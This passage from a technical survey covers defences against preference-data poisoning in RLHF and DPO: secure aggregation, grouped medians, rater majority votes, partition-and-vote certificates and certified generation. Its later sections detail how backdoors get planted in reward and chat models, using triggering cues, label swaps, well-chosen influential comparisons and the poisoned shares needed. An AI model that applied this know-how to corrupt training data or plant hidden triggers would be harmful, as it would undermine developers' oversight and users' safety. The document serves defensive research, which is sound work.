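The developer also has to decide whether to limit each device's total, its count for each subject, or both. Suppose the labels cover 20 subjects, each honest rater gives five labels on each, and each device reports a separate count for every subject. If the only rule is a cap of 100 labels on each device's total, the 50 attackers can put all their labels on one subject. They would then supply 5,000 labels on it, compared with 4,750 from the 950 honest raters. A cap of five labels per subject cuts the attackers' share back to 5%. Proof systems often support both limits,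 one on the overall norm and one on the largest single entry.

For model updates, the right norm bound depends on the model and changes during training. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients openly report the norms of their updates so the server can set the bound at 1.5 times the median. A minority of false reports cannot move the median far, and they argue that the norm reveals little private information.

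In their experiments, suitable bounds stopped every single-round attack. They also stopped an attacker who controlled one client in every round and targeted a common kind of image, such as ordinary handwritten sevens. Honest clients had many such images, and their updates kept correcting the error. The defence weakened as the attacker's share grew, and on the digit task, attacks succeeded more than half the time once the attacker controlled 27% of the clients in each round.

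The bound slowed attacks on rare images but did not prevent them, because honest clients had few examples that would correct the model. An attacker with one client in every round needed 75 rounds on the digit task and 500 on the photographs to make the model misclassify half of the targeted images. A preference dataset has the same weakness on subjects that few raters see. Lycklama and colleagues consider this kind of attack unlikely on a network of many millions of phones, where a given client seldom takes part. A pool of 1,000 raters who contribute every week offers less protection.

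### The cost of checking

Proofs about long lists of numbers take a lot of computation, and most recent work tries to reduce it. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) replaces the exact check of an update's norm with a random check, which an oversized update has a limited chance of passing.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of times the server has to wait for clients. The system encrypts each update with a short key and adds the encrypted updates. A group of helper clients then recovers the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the total. The main steps use simple arithmetic, so clients can efficiently prove they did them correctly. The system needs three rounds of messages, however many clients take part. The most comparable earlier system needs between 9 and 13 rounds for 1,000 clients, although each client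 does somewhat less computation.

The system guarantees that dishonest clients can affect the result only by entering false values within the permitted range, and that they cannot block the sum. In some earlier systems, the server had to abandon the calculation once it detected a cheat, so a single client could stop training by cheating openly. Ma and colleagues tested parameters that allow for up to 5% dishonest clients, the same share as in the running example.

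Both this guarantee and the proof of privacy assume that the server follows the protocol. Ma and colleagues explain that input checks make it harder to prove privacy against a malicious server. The standard proof technique relies on changing certain random values later, which is impossible once a client has proved a statement about them. Ma and colleagues also note that some earlier papers claimed privacy against a malicious server without a proof that covered the input checks.

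No proof from a client can stop a dishonest platform that runs the server from decoding the correct total and then training on a different one.

### Robust rules inside the cryptography

A server could apply a median or a distance-based rule if the clients, or several servers, computed it jointly on hidden values. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) describes such a system, BREA, for a single server. Each client splits its update into shares and distributes them to the other clients. The clients use the shares to calculate the distance between each pair of updates and send the results to the server. The server discards the outliers and tells the clients which updates to add.

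With N clients, of whom A are dishonest, D drop out and T may pool their information to spy on others, the guarantees hold if

N ≥ 2A + 1 + max(k + 2, D + 2T),

where k is the number of updates in the final sum. The largest test had 40 clients, 12 of them dishonest. Under this condition, at most 13 of the 40 updates can go into the sum, and at most seven clients can spy together even if nobody drops out. Dishonest clients thus use up the margin that would otherwise protect privacy.

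Total communication and computation grow with the square of the number of clients, and the server learns all the distances. The distances may reveal little about updates with many parameters, but if each rater submitted only one count, the distances and the sum would determine every rater's count up to a mirror image. The theory also assumes that all clients have similar data, and So and colleagues acknowledge that distance alone can't distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

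Using two or more servers adds less overhead. A client can send a random number to one server and its true value minus that number to the other. Neither server learns anything alone, but together they can compute sums, check ranges or apply a robust rule. The raters then have to trust the servers not to collude, which Lycklama and colleagues say is hard to arrange in practice. A company that runs both servers can combine their data, and Ma and colleagues add that hiring an outside operator brings engineering costs and operational risks.

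*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) removes the central server. The participants select a random committee, large enough that most of its members are almost certainly honest, and the committee applies the robust rule to shares of everyone's updates. Each member sends the result to every participant, and participants accept the majority's version. A dishonest minority on the committee can therefore neither read the updates nor falsify the result, so the design also protects against tampering by whoever does the aggregation. With 1,000 participants and a model of 100,000 parameters, aggregation took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. The design is better suited to banks or hospitals that can keep their computers online than to people who rate answers on their phones.

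Even when the developer can compute a robust rule, an attacker may design updates that evade it. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes attacks that pull the average in a harmful direction while staying within the normal range of each parameter or close to honest updates. These attacks exploit the error floor that remains even below a rule's breakdown point, and cryptography doesn't change that floor.

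### Sums over small groups

A simpler compromise is to divide the clients into groups, run secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the group averages. The server sees each group's average but not any individual client's contribution.

One dishonest client can set its group's total to anything, so the total is reliable only if every member is honest. If 5% of clients are dishonest, a random group of ten has no dishonest members with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table applies this to the running example, in which 50 of the 1,000 raters are attackers and the honest raters average 60%.

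| Raters per group | Groups | Groups with an attacker | Shift in the median | Fewest raters behind each sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 0.3 points | 1 |
| 5 | 200 | 23% | 0.8 points | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 40% | 1.5 points | 6 |
| 20 | 50 | 64% | No limit | 11 |

The shifts are calculated assuming that every group with an attacker reports an extreme total, and they exclude sampling error. With groups of 20, most groups contain an attacker, so the 50 attackers control the median even though they are only 5% of the raters.

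If the attackers can choose their groups, they will spread out, one to a group, and reach 50 groups. The developer then needs more than 100 groups, which means at most nine raters in each. Random assignment raises the limit to about 13, because some groups get two or more attackers by chance. With groups of 12, attackers would reach 60% of the groups by spreading out, but only about 46% under random assignment. As with random samples of labels, the developer has to draw the groups after the attackers have committed their accounts. In general, the largest safe group size is roughly 1/(2α) if attackers can choose their groups and 0.7/α if they can't, so doubling the number of attackers halves it.

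Privacy requires larger groups. The last column of the table uses the thresholds that Bonawitz and colleagues give for a dishonest server acting alone. Such a server can pretend that some clients have dropped out, so in a group of five it can obtain a sum over as few as three people. Even the sum over all five may reveal a lot. If five raters each answered 100 questions and together chose the cautious answer 480 times, each of them chose it at least 80 times.

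Attackers who share what they know with the server weaken privacy further, because the server can subtract their counts from the total. The protocol can tolerate one such client in a group of five, but about four of the 200 groups would contain two or more. Collecting the same 1,000 counts several times with different groups is also risky, because each collection gives the server up to 200 new equations. After about six collections, there are more equations than unknown counts, and the server can solve for every rater's count. Keeping the groups fixed avoids this problem but gives attackers time to learn who is in which group.

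Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, analyse training that averages updates within random groups and then applies a robust rule across them. They note that it combines naturally with secure aggregation, provided that the server and the clients don't collude. Their results cover models with d parameters trained by N clients with m examples each. Up to constants, no method can guarantee that the trained parameters will be closer to the best ones than

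√(α/m + d/(Nm)).

Taking the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately gives an error of order √(αd/m + d²/(Nm)), larger by a factor of √d. With α = 5%, 1,000 clients, 100 examples each and 100 parameters, the two expressions come to about 0.04 and 0.4. Rules that look for directions in which the updates vary too much come within a logarithmic factor of the optimum when applied to group averages. The breakdown point is one half for the simple medians, but the paper does not determine it for the grouped methods. The theory assumes a loss with a single minimum, so it covers a linear reward model with a suitable penalty on large weights but not a neural network.

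These rates suggest that grouping leaves the error floor nearly unchanged until the median breaks down, whereas the floor in the table rises with group size, because the two rest on different assumptions. Groups of size s multiply the corrupted share by about s and divide the variance of the honest averages by s. If the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, the floor depends on the product of the corrupted share and the variance, which stays the same. If the honest averages follow a bell curve, as in the table, the floor depends on the corrupted share times the standard deviation, which grows by a factor of √s.

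Groups also work less well when honest raters disagree. If observed shares vary with a standard deviation of 11 points, the shift rises to about 1.9 points for groups of five and 3.5 for groups of ten. A plain average of all 1,000 counts with range proofs shifts by only two points and gives much better privacy. Range proofs are often the better choice for preference counts, which have a natural range, while grouping is more useful for model updates, where honest values have no obvious limit. A developer can also combine the two methods, so that a single attacker in a group of 20 can raise the group's average by only two points and attackers can no longer shift the median by an unlimited amount.

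### Preference labels in practice

No developer appears to have publicly described a deployed system that collects human preference labels for a chat model through secure aggregation. Phone keyboards are the standard example of deployed federated training, whereas data vendors deliver labels in a form the developer can read.

Size is one obstacle. Ma and colleagues tested updates of up to about 16,000 numbers and say that large language models are out of scope, because federated training of such models is generally impractical. A linear reward model with a few thousand features would fit within that limit. The developer already has the prompts and answers, so the server could calculate the features of each pair and send the difference between them, x, to the rater's device. With weights w and a label y that equals 1 if the rater prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, the device would contribute

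(y − σ(w·x))x

to the update. The factor in front of x always lies between −1 and 1, so the norm of x provides a ready-made bound for each label. The server could then learn the reward weights without seeing who preferred what.

But the developer would lose most of the defences from earlier sections. Unless the raters agreed to reveal their labels, it could not compare their batches, check their answers to gold questions or reread labels after discovering an attack. Paid raters have usually accepted that the developer will see their labels, so hiding them would weaken security for privacy the raters didn't ask for. The case for hiding labels is stronger with ordinary users, whose conversations may be private and who often give too few labels for batch comparisons to help.

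## Majority votes and partitioned training

A developer who can read individual labels can pay several raters to judge the same comparison and keep the majority's answer. The developer can also hold the vote after training, by splitting the labels into parts, training a separate model on each, and having the models vote on every output. Both methods protect only against tampering that happens before the vote and affects a minority of the voters.

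### Several raters per comparison

Suppose the developer in the running example spends its 100,000 labels on 20,000 comparisons, each with five randomly assigned raters. Honest raters always agree, and the attackers, who are 5% of raters, always choose the other answer. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five raters are attackers, which has a probability of

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

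About 23 of the 20,000 majority labels are then wrong. An insider who edits 5% of the records after the vote makes 1,000 labels wrong, because no later vote corrects them.

Honest raters seldom agree that well. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, a 2020 paper, lists 14 crowdsourcing datasets, and in nine of them the average rater's error rate was between 26% and 43%. Preferences have no answer key, but the majority opinion of the whole population can serve as a substitute.

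If honest raters give the right answer 70% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 83.7% of the time without an attack. If 5% of raters are attackers, each label is right 66.5% of the time and the vote is right 78.8% of the time. The attack lowers the vote's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, almost as much as reversing 5% of the majority labels after the vote. With one rater per comparison, the drop would be only 3.5 points.

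The vote protects against so little tampering because honest raters also make mistakes. A single attacker can decide a vote of five only when the other four raters split two against two. That never happens if those four are honest and unanimous, but if each is right 70% of the time, it happens in 26% of comparisons.

| Raters per comparison | Majority right, no attack | Majority right, 5% attackers | Loss |
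|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 66.5% | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.8% | 4.9 points |
| 11 | 92.2% | 87.5% | 4.6 points |
| 25 | 98.3% | 95.7% | 2.6 points |

With 25 raters per comparison, the same budget covers only 4,000 comparisons. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a general bound in which the number of raters needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the average error rate. The attack raises η from 30% to 33.5%, which increases that number by 47%. Once attackers exceed about 29% of the pool, fewer than half of all labels are correct, and adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate.

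Disagreement also stops being a useful warning sign when honest raters make mistakes. If honest raters always agree, any dissent exposes an attacker, but if they are right 70% of the time, 83% of comparisons contain some dissent without an attack and 87% with one.

Keeping only the winning label also exaggerates modest preferences in the reward model. A 70% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, but majority labels from five raters produce a gap of 1.64. A developer who keeps all five labels avoids this distortion and can recount the votes if someone edits the result.

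### Attackers who choose what to label

Under random assignment, attackers make up an average of one in 20 raters on each comparison. If they can choose their comparisons, as on many public websites, three of them can label the same one. With 5,000 labels, they can then win 1,666 votes, or 8.3% of the total, even if all the honest raters disagree with them. That is about 70 times as many votes as they would win under random assignment, and they could include every comparison on one subject.

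A site that accepts unlimited labels is even more exposed. In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) prove that when honest raters never make mistakes and at most r of them judge each comparison, r + 1 attackers who label everything wrongly can reverse every majority. With five honest labels per comparison, six attackers are enough, however large the pool is.

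Their remedy uses the links between each rater's labels. For every disputed comparison, the algorithm blames one rater on each side, spreading the blame as evenly as it can. It then accepts the answer whose blamed rater has less total blame. If six attackers dispute all 20,000 comparisons, each is blamed for more than 3,000, while 1,000 honest raters are blamed for about 20 each. The paper's bound then limits the attackers to about 240 reversals, whatever they answer. However, the bound grows with the share of honest raters who ever make mistakes. If all of them do, as is likely with preferences, the bound guarantees nothing.

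*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* shows how to estimate raters' error rates even if almost half of them collude. It assumes that the other raters make mistakes independently and that each has the same error rate on every comparison. A constant error rate is also doubtful for preferences, since some pairs are much closer than others.

No rule can prevent all the damage if it has no outside information about the raters or the comparisons. Attackers can judge the same comparisons as some honest raters and give the opposite answers, which leaves the rule no basis for identifying the honest side. If the same five honest raters always judge the same 100 comparisons, 50 attackers can mirror ten such groups, and in the worst case any rule gets at least 500 of those 1,000 comparisons wrong. If the developer mixes the honest raters at random across comparisons, any 50 of them will include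 all the honest raters for only a few comparisons, and the unavoidable damage falls to around ten comparisons.

The attacker may also compromise a rater after seeing which rater will judge which items. *Adversarial Task Allocation* (2017) studies the resulting trade-off. Giving the best raters the most work improves quality but also makes them the most valuable targets.

### Splitting the data and voting at the end

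A vote among raters cannot undo later edits to the file. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, moved the vote to the end of training. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute a number from each training item with a fixed hash function, and use it to assign the item to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new question to all k models and return the most common answer.

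The part an item goes into must depend only on the item itself. If the developer assigned items to parts in file order, an attacker could insert one at the top, shift all the others and change every part.

The guarantee comes from counting votes. Adding or removing one item changes one part, and therefore at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the result cannot change as long as the number of poisoned items is less than

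(V₁ − V₂)/2.

Suppose the developer splits the 100,000 labels into 100 parts, trains a reward model on each, and takes a majority vote on which of two answers is better. If 80 models rate A higher and 20 rate B higher, adding or removing up to 29 items cannot reverse the result. An edited item counts twice, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. If the attacker can only flip labels, the developer can avoid the double count by assigning items to parts with a hash of the prompt and answers alone.

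This certificate needs no assumptions about the data or the kind of model, and it holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the training. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors (behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is in the prompt), provided the cue would not work without poisoned data.

The weakness of a partition certificate is that it tolerates few bad labels. Even a unanimous vote among 100 models tolerates only 49, or 0.05% of the labels. To withstand 5,000 bad labels, the developer would need more than 10,000 parts with fewer than ten labels in each. The bounds from robust statistics in earlier sections are still informative when 5% of labels are corrupt, but they limit an average error and rely on assumptions about the honest data. A partition certificate instead guarantees that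 one particular output does not change.

Other defences may not be able to do much better than partitioning. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if even the best learner needs n honest items to get an answer right, a dataset of N items can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. Partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit.

Levine and Feizi's image experiments show the downside of smaller parts. The last column gives the attack size that the certificate covers for at least half of the test images.

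| Task | Parts | Accuracy | Poisoned items tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| The same | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| The same | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| The same, label flips only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| The same, label flips only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger lead in the vote, but each model learns from less data. On the photographs, splitting further made the models so inaccurate that the certificate shrank. The label-only version avoids this because all its models share features learned from the unlabelled photographs, which are assumed to be clean.

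### Splitting by rater

Splitting by comparison is a suitable defense against an attacker who can alter a few scattered records, but not against one who controls a rater. One rater's 100 labels would fall into about 63 of the 100 parts, so in the worst case a single dishonest rater could control the vote. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) likewise object that a limit on the number of poisoned items does not describe a source that corrupts everything it supplies.

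The same counting argument works for whole raters if the developer hashes each rater's pseudonym, so that all 100 of a rater's labels go to one part. With 250 parts of about four raters each, 50 attackers can corrupt at most 50 models, so they cannot reverse any result with at least 176 of the 250 votes. The developer has to keep the pseudonyms until training, and every fake account counts as another attacker. A dishonest platform could still corrupt all 250 parts by changing one label in each.

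### Tampering that reaches every model

The certificate fails if one act of tampering can change all the models. A developer would normally start every model from the same pretrained chat model. The vote then protects against bad preference data but not against a backdoor in that starting model, which all the others would inherit.

A shared reward model has a similar effect. If the developer trains one on all the labels and uses it to tune 100 chat models, a single bad label can influence all 100. Each part of the data needs its own reward model, trained only on that part's labels.

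Even minor calculations shared across parts can break the guarantee, because they let one item affect many parts. Levine and Feizi found and corrected a case in which an existing image-training program rescaled its inputs with averages from the whole dataset, even when it trained on a small subset. A filter fitted to the pooled labels before the split would cause the same problem.

The certificate does not cover edits to the vote count or the winning answer. It also does not apply to a single "student" model that the developer trains on the ensemble's answers to save computing power. A few poisoned items can leave most of those answers unchanged but still reverse the ones decided by close votes, and the student learns from the reversed answers too.

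### Certificates for generated text

A chat model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences those that follow. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on every token. The ensemble adds the winner to the text, and all the models continue from there. The text is guaranteed to stay the same up to the first token whose lead in the vote is too small.

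The experiments split Anthropic's preference dataset into 20 parts and used DPO to tune three small models with one to four billion parameters. A vote among 20 models can tolerate at most nine poisoned items, which would be 0.009% of the labels in the running example. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Guarantee | 1 poisoned item | 9 poisoned items |
|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change (share of prompts) | 86–95% | 10–46% |
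| Average opening that cannot change | 5.8–6.3 tokens | 0.3–0.5 tokens |
| The same, with a run-off between the leading tokens | 8.0–8.3 tokens | 0.8–1.3 tokens |
| Average stretch of a given harmful answer that the attacker cannot induce | 20–25 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

The last row gives a weaker guarantee, but often a more useful one, since replacing one harmless wording with another does no damage. Ghitu and Wicker also calculate a collective certificate, which keeps this figure above 21 tokens with nine poisoned items. The certificate assumes the attacker must use the same poisoned items to succeed on many prompts, so it does not help against an attacker who targets only one prompt.

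They report accuracy only for a different task, in which the model has to call the right software tool. The training data was 50,000 example calls rather than preferences, split into 500 parts of 100. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble choose another valid call. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

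In a separate experiment, Ghitu and Wicker planted backdoors by poisoning 10% of the preference data. The attacks succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the ensemble of 20. The certificate cannot explain the difference, because that much poisoned data reaches all 20 parts and makes up about 10% of each. The ensemble may have done better partly because each of its models trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and so had less chance to learn the backdoor.

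### Whole answers

None of these certificates guarantees that an open-ended answer of ordinary length will stay the same. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a different guarantee that applies to whole answers. Their method draws an answer from one of k models, chosen at random, and calculates how likely each model was to produce it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R answers in a row, it abstains. The chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, however the others behave.

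This guarantee depends on the number of unsafe models, but training each model on a separate part of the data can turn it into a guarantee about the number of poisoned items. With 20 parts and s = 11, nine poisoned items can make at most nine models unsafe. If each of the other 11 models has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer and R = 100, the method's chance of giving one is at most one in 10,000, regardless of the answer's length.

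However, the method may rarely answer. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same text. When Narang and colleagues tested the method on models that had each learned a different opening line, it abstained on every request. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a modified version that excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task. This version also has a provable limit on risk, but it still needs more safe models than unsafe ones.

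Narang and colleagues avoid most abstentions by checking agreement at every token. They train one model per data source and change the base model's probability for a token only if every source model moved it in the same direction. They then train a single student model on the answers this produces. In one test, up to three of four source models had learned from bad medical advice. The student gave bad advice in at most 5% of its medical answers and scored 86–88% on the intended language task, compared with 66% before fine-tuning. The method provides no certificate, relies on a clean base model, and has been tested only on supervised fine-tuning.

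### Reward-model ensembles

Partitioned reward models could certify a choice between two given answers, as in the 80-to-20 example, but nobody appears to have published such a certificate for preference data. Developers often build reward-model ensembles by training every member on the same labels from different random starting points. This can reduce errors that vary between members, but every member still trains on any poisoned labels.

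*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes a pair of reward models that filter each other's training data. When noise corrupted 40% of the labels, this filtering raised scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points. Deliberate poisoning could be harder to filter if it misled both models in the same way. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes or down-weights the comparisons that most influence training, rather than using an ensemble. Removal works best when the attacker has concentrated on those comparisons.

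Some recent guarantees don't use partitions. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) bound the harm from an attacker who watches training and adapts, a realistic threat when a developer keeps updating a model on users' feedback. They can compute the bound for simple cases such as a linear reward on fixed features. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes tampering during data collection from tampering afterwards, and certifies both individual actions and total reward. It covers general reinforcement learning from recorded data, not chat models.

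Certifying a reward-model ensemble would not certify the chat model tuned on its scores, because the certificate covers one pair of answers at a time and tuning uses scores for many answers. A few poisoned items could reverse the closest votes, and tuning would then reward the wrong answers.

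## From corrupted labels to a reward model and a tuned model

In RLHF, a false preference label changes the chat model only if the reward model learns the error and reinforcement learning then turns that error into behaviour. DPO skips the reward model and tunes the chat model on the labels directly. A dishonest training platform can alter the reward model or the chat model directly, without using false labels.

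### Why reinforcement learning blunts some attacks

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr tested the whole chain by trying to plant a backdoor that would make a model comply with harmful requests whenever a cue appeared in the prompt. They started from about 42,500 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, in which raters had picked the less harmful of two answers. In some comparisons, they added the cue to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured how often each gave the safer answer the higher score.

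| Comparisons altered | Accuracy without the cue | With the cue, 7 billion | With the cue, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73–77% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 4% | 74–76% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74–77% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74–75% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Altering 212 of the comparisons (0.5%) cut average accuracy on prompts with the cue from 75% to 44%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed even when 10% of the comparisons were altered, so a standard test would have missed the attack.

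The chat models, which the researchers tuned with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), were harder to corrupt. The harmful behaviour appeared only when the researchers had altered about 5% of the comparisons. In the running example, that is all the comparisons the 50 dishonest raters can alter. The attack would also work only if these raters could write their own prompts, since a rater who judges other people's prompts cannot insert a cue.

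The reward model's accuracy explains part of the gap between 0.5% and 5%. A reward model that is right 44% of the time is close to chance, so it gives reinforcement learning little consistent signal favouring harmful answers. But accuracy was almost the same at 4%, where the attack failed, as at 5%, where it worked, so some other factor must matter too.

One likely factor is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model produces. Suppose the model answers harmfully on one in 500 prompts that contain the cue. If the attacker altered 5% of the comparisons, one pass through the prompts includes about 2,100 with the cue and yields about four harmful answers to reward. At 0.5%, it probably yields none. Consistent with this, the attack worked at 3% when training included a second pass. It also worked at 3% when it concentrated on a single subject, although the behaviour then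 spread little to other subjects.

The penalty that holds the model near its starting point is another obstacle. If training reached the exact optimum, the tuned model would give each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting probability, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. For harmful answers to rise from one in 500 to one in two, their reward must exceed that of the other answers by about 6.2β. The reward model therefore has to prefer harmful answers by a wide margin, and Rando and Tramèr found that the margin grew as they altered more comparisons.

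The 5% threshold comes from one experimental set-up. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning. New prompts from other people would rarely contain the cue, so training would have few chances to reinforce the response to it. But the set-up also limited the attacker, who worked with answers from older models and could not design prompts for the model under attack.

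### Poisoning under DPO

With DPO, the model doesn't have to stumble on the harmful answer, because the dataset already contains it and marks it as preferred. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, altered the same Anthropic data in the same way and tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They compared altering comparisons at random with choosing them by means of a model already trained on the clean data. GPT-4 then rated the answers to prompts with the cue from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. These are the ratings for Llama 2 after five passes through the data:

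| Comparisons altered | Chosen at random | Chosen with a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Altering a well-chosen 0.5% of the comparisons did as much harm as altering 4% at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast this 0.5% with the 4% or more that earlier attacks on PPO required, but those attacks differed in both the training method and how the comparisons were chosen. Random attacks needed roughly 4–5% under either method, so the reduction comes mainly from the choice of comparisons. Careful choice seems to help more under DPO, since Rando and Tramèr gained little under PPO from picking the comparisons with the largest difference in harm. The measured harm from random attacks fell when the altered share rose from 4% to 5%, so differences of half a point in that measure may be noise.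 After only two passes through the training data, the well-chosen 0.5% had almost no effect.

Choosing comparisons this way requires the whole dataset and knowledge of the model that the developer will tune. The best choices for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models. In the running example, the best 500 comparisons would probably be scattered over hundreds of raters' batches, so no small group of raters could alter them all. A training platform has the file and the model, so it could find and alter all 500.

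Being able to write prompts mattered even more. The attack was much weaker when the attacker only swapped labels and added no cue. Well-chosen swaps without a cue did less harm than random swaps with one, and it took well-chosen swaps in 25% of the data to match random swaps in 50%. A developer can therefore take away the raters' most effective attack by having different people write prompts and judge answers, as Rando and Tramèr also suggest.

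Filtering was less promising. Some filters for image datasets detect poisoned images by their unusual representations inside the trained network. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that altered comparisons did not stand out in this way, even when they made up 5% of the data.

### Differences between models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 21 models, again mostly with DPO. In one test, they added a cue to 3% of the comparisons and rewrote the preferred answers to mention a chosen company or political topic. A vendor or platform that can edit the answers could do this, but a rater could not. Averaged over four targets, the share of answers that mentioned the target rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the least resistant.

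Model size did not predict resistance. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the rise grew from 8 points for the smallest model to 78 for the largest, but in the Yi-1.5 family it shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7. A developer therefore cannot apply a threshold measured on one model to another.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered comparisons and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. For one Llama 3 model and one target, the fitted line is

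ln(mention rate) = 143.37 × (share altered) − 7.41.

In Fu and colleagues' fitted line, each extra percentage point of altered data multiplies the mention rate by 4.2. The rate is about 0.06% with no poisoning, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. This suggests that, at least for this model, poisoning has very little effect below 1% and that the effect then climbs steeply. That is a narrower claim than their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can have a substantial impact.

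A second test swapped labels to make the model's answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness, when the cue was present. On average, this lowered the targeted quality by 30.0 points under DPO and 22.7 under IPO, a variant that limits overfitting. The drop was 28.6 points under rDPO, which corrects for random label flips and is the algorithm behind Zhou and colleagues' DPO guarantee. The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, but this attacker flipped only labels on prompts with the cue.

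### How many labels an attacker needs

These experiments do not establish the minimum number of false labels an attack needs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves lower bounds on this number for a simplified DPO in which a model's log-probabilities depend on weighted sums of known features. The attacker wants training to converge to particular weights, which represent the target behaviour.

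In the earlier example of an answer that 70% of raters prefer, flipping one label changed the pull on the score gap by exactly 1. It would have done so at any score gap. In the same way, each flip in this model shifts the total pull on the weights by a fixed amount, which is at most 2β. At the target weights, the clean data exert some pull G back towards the original behaviour, and the attacker has to cancel it. That takes at least

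G/(2β)

flips. For a single pair of answers, the calculation can be exact. If 70% of raters prefer A and the attacker wants an even split, the honest labels pull towards A with a net force of 0.2 per label. The attacker must therefore flip 20% of them, which matches the breakdown point found earlier for the direction of that preference.

A stronger bound accounts for direction. Flips that all push the weights the same way add up in full, but K equal pushes at right angles to each other combine to only √K times the strength of one. If the comparisons in a dataset are varied enough, this bound can certify that no K flips will reach the target. Each certificate covers only one target, though, and developers worry about many. The paper's experiments on real preferences used at most 401 comparisons, with targets the researchers had already made reachable.

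Counting the label flips in a known attack can overstate how many the attacker needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies a reward model with fixed features. The labels affect this model only through one total per feature, so two sets of flips that change these totals by the same amounts produce the same reward model. If an attack flips 700 labels towards A and 500 towards B on comparisons with identical features, the attacker can get the same result by flipping 200 towards A.

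Their method searches for the equivalent of a planned attack that needs the fewest label flips, and they also prove a lower limit on that number. Let v be the part of the planned label changes that affects the feature totals. The number of flips is at least the sum of the squares of v's entries, divided by the largest entry in absolute value. If the example involves N comparisons, each entry of v is 200/N and the limit is exactly 200. The reduction in flips is greatest when the model has few features and many comparisons, because more sets of flips are then equivalent. The theory assumes the attacker can change each label's probability by a fraction, so an attack limited to whole flips may need more.

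An attacker who can add invented comparisons has more freedom. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this attacker can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. Its upper bounds on the number of additions needed grow in proportion to the amount of clean data. It also concludes that DPO becomes more resistant relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the starting model.

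That conclusion depends on a lower bound for DPO of roughly

3.6λD² − n,

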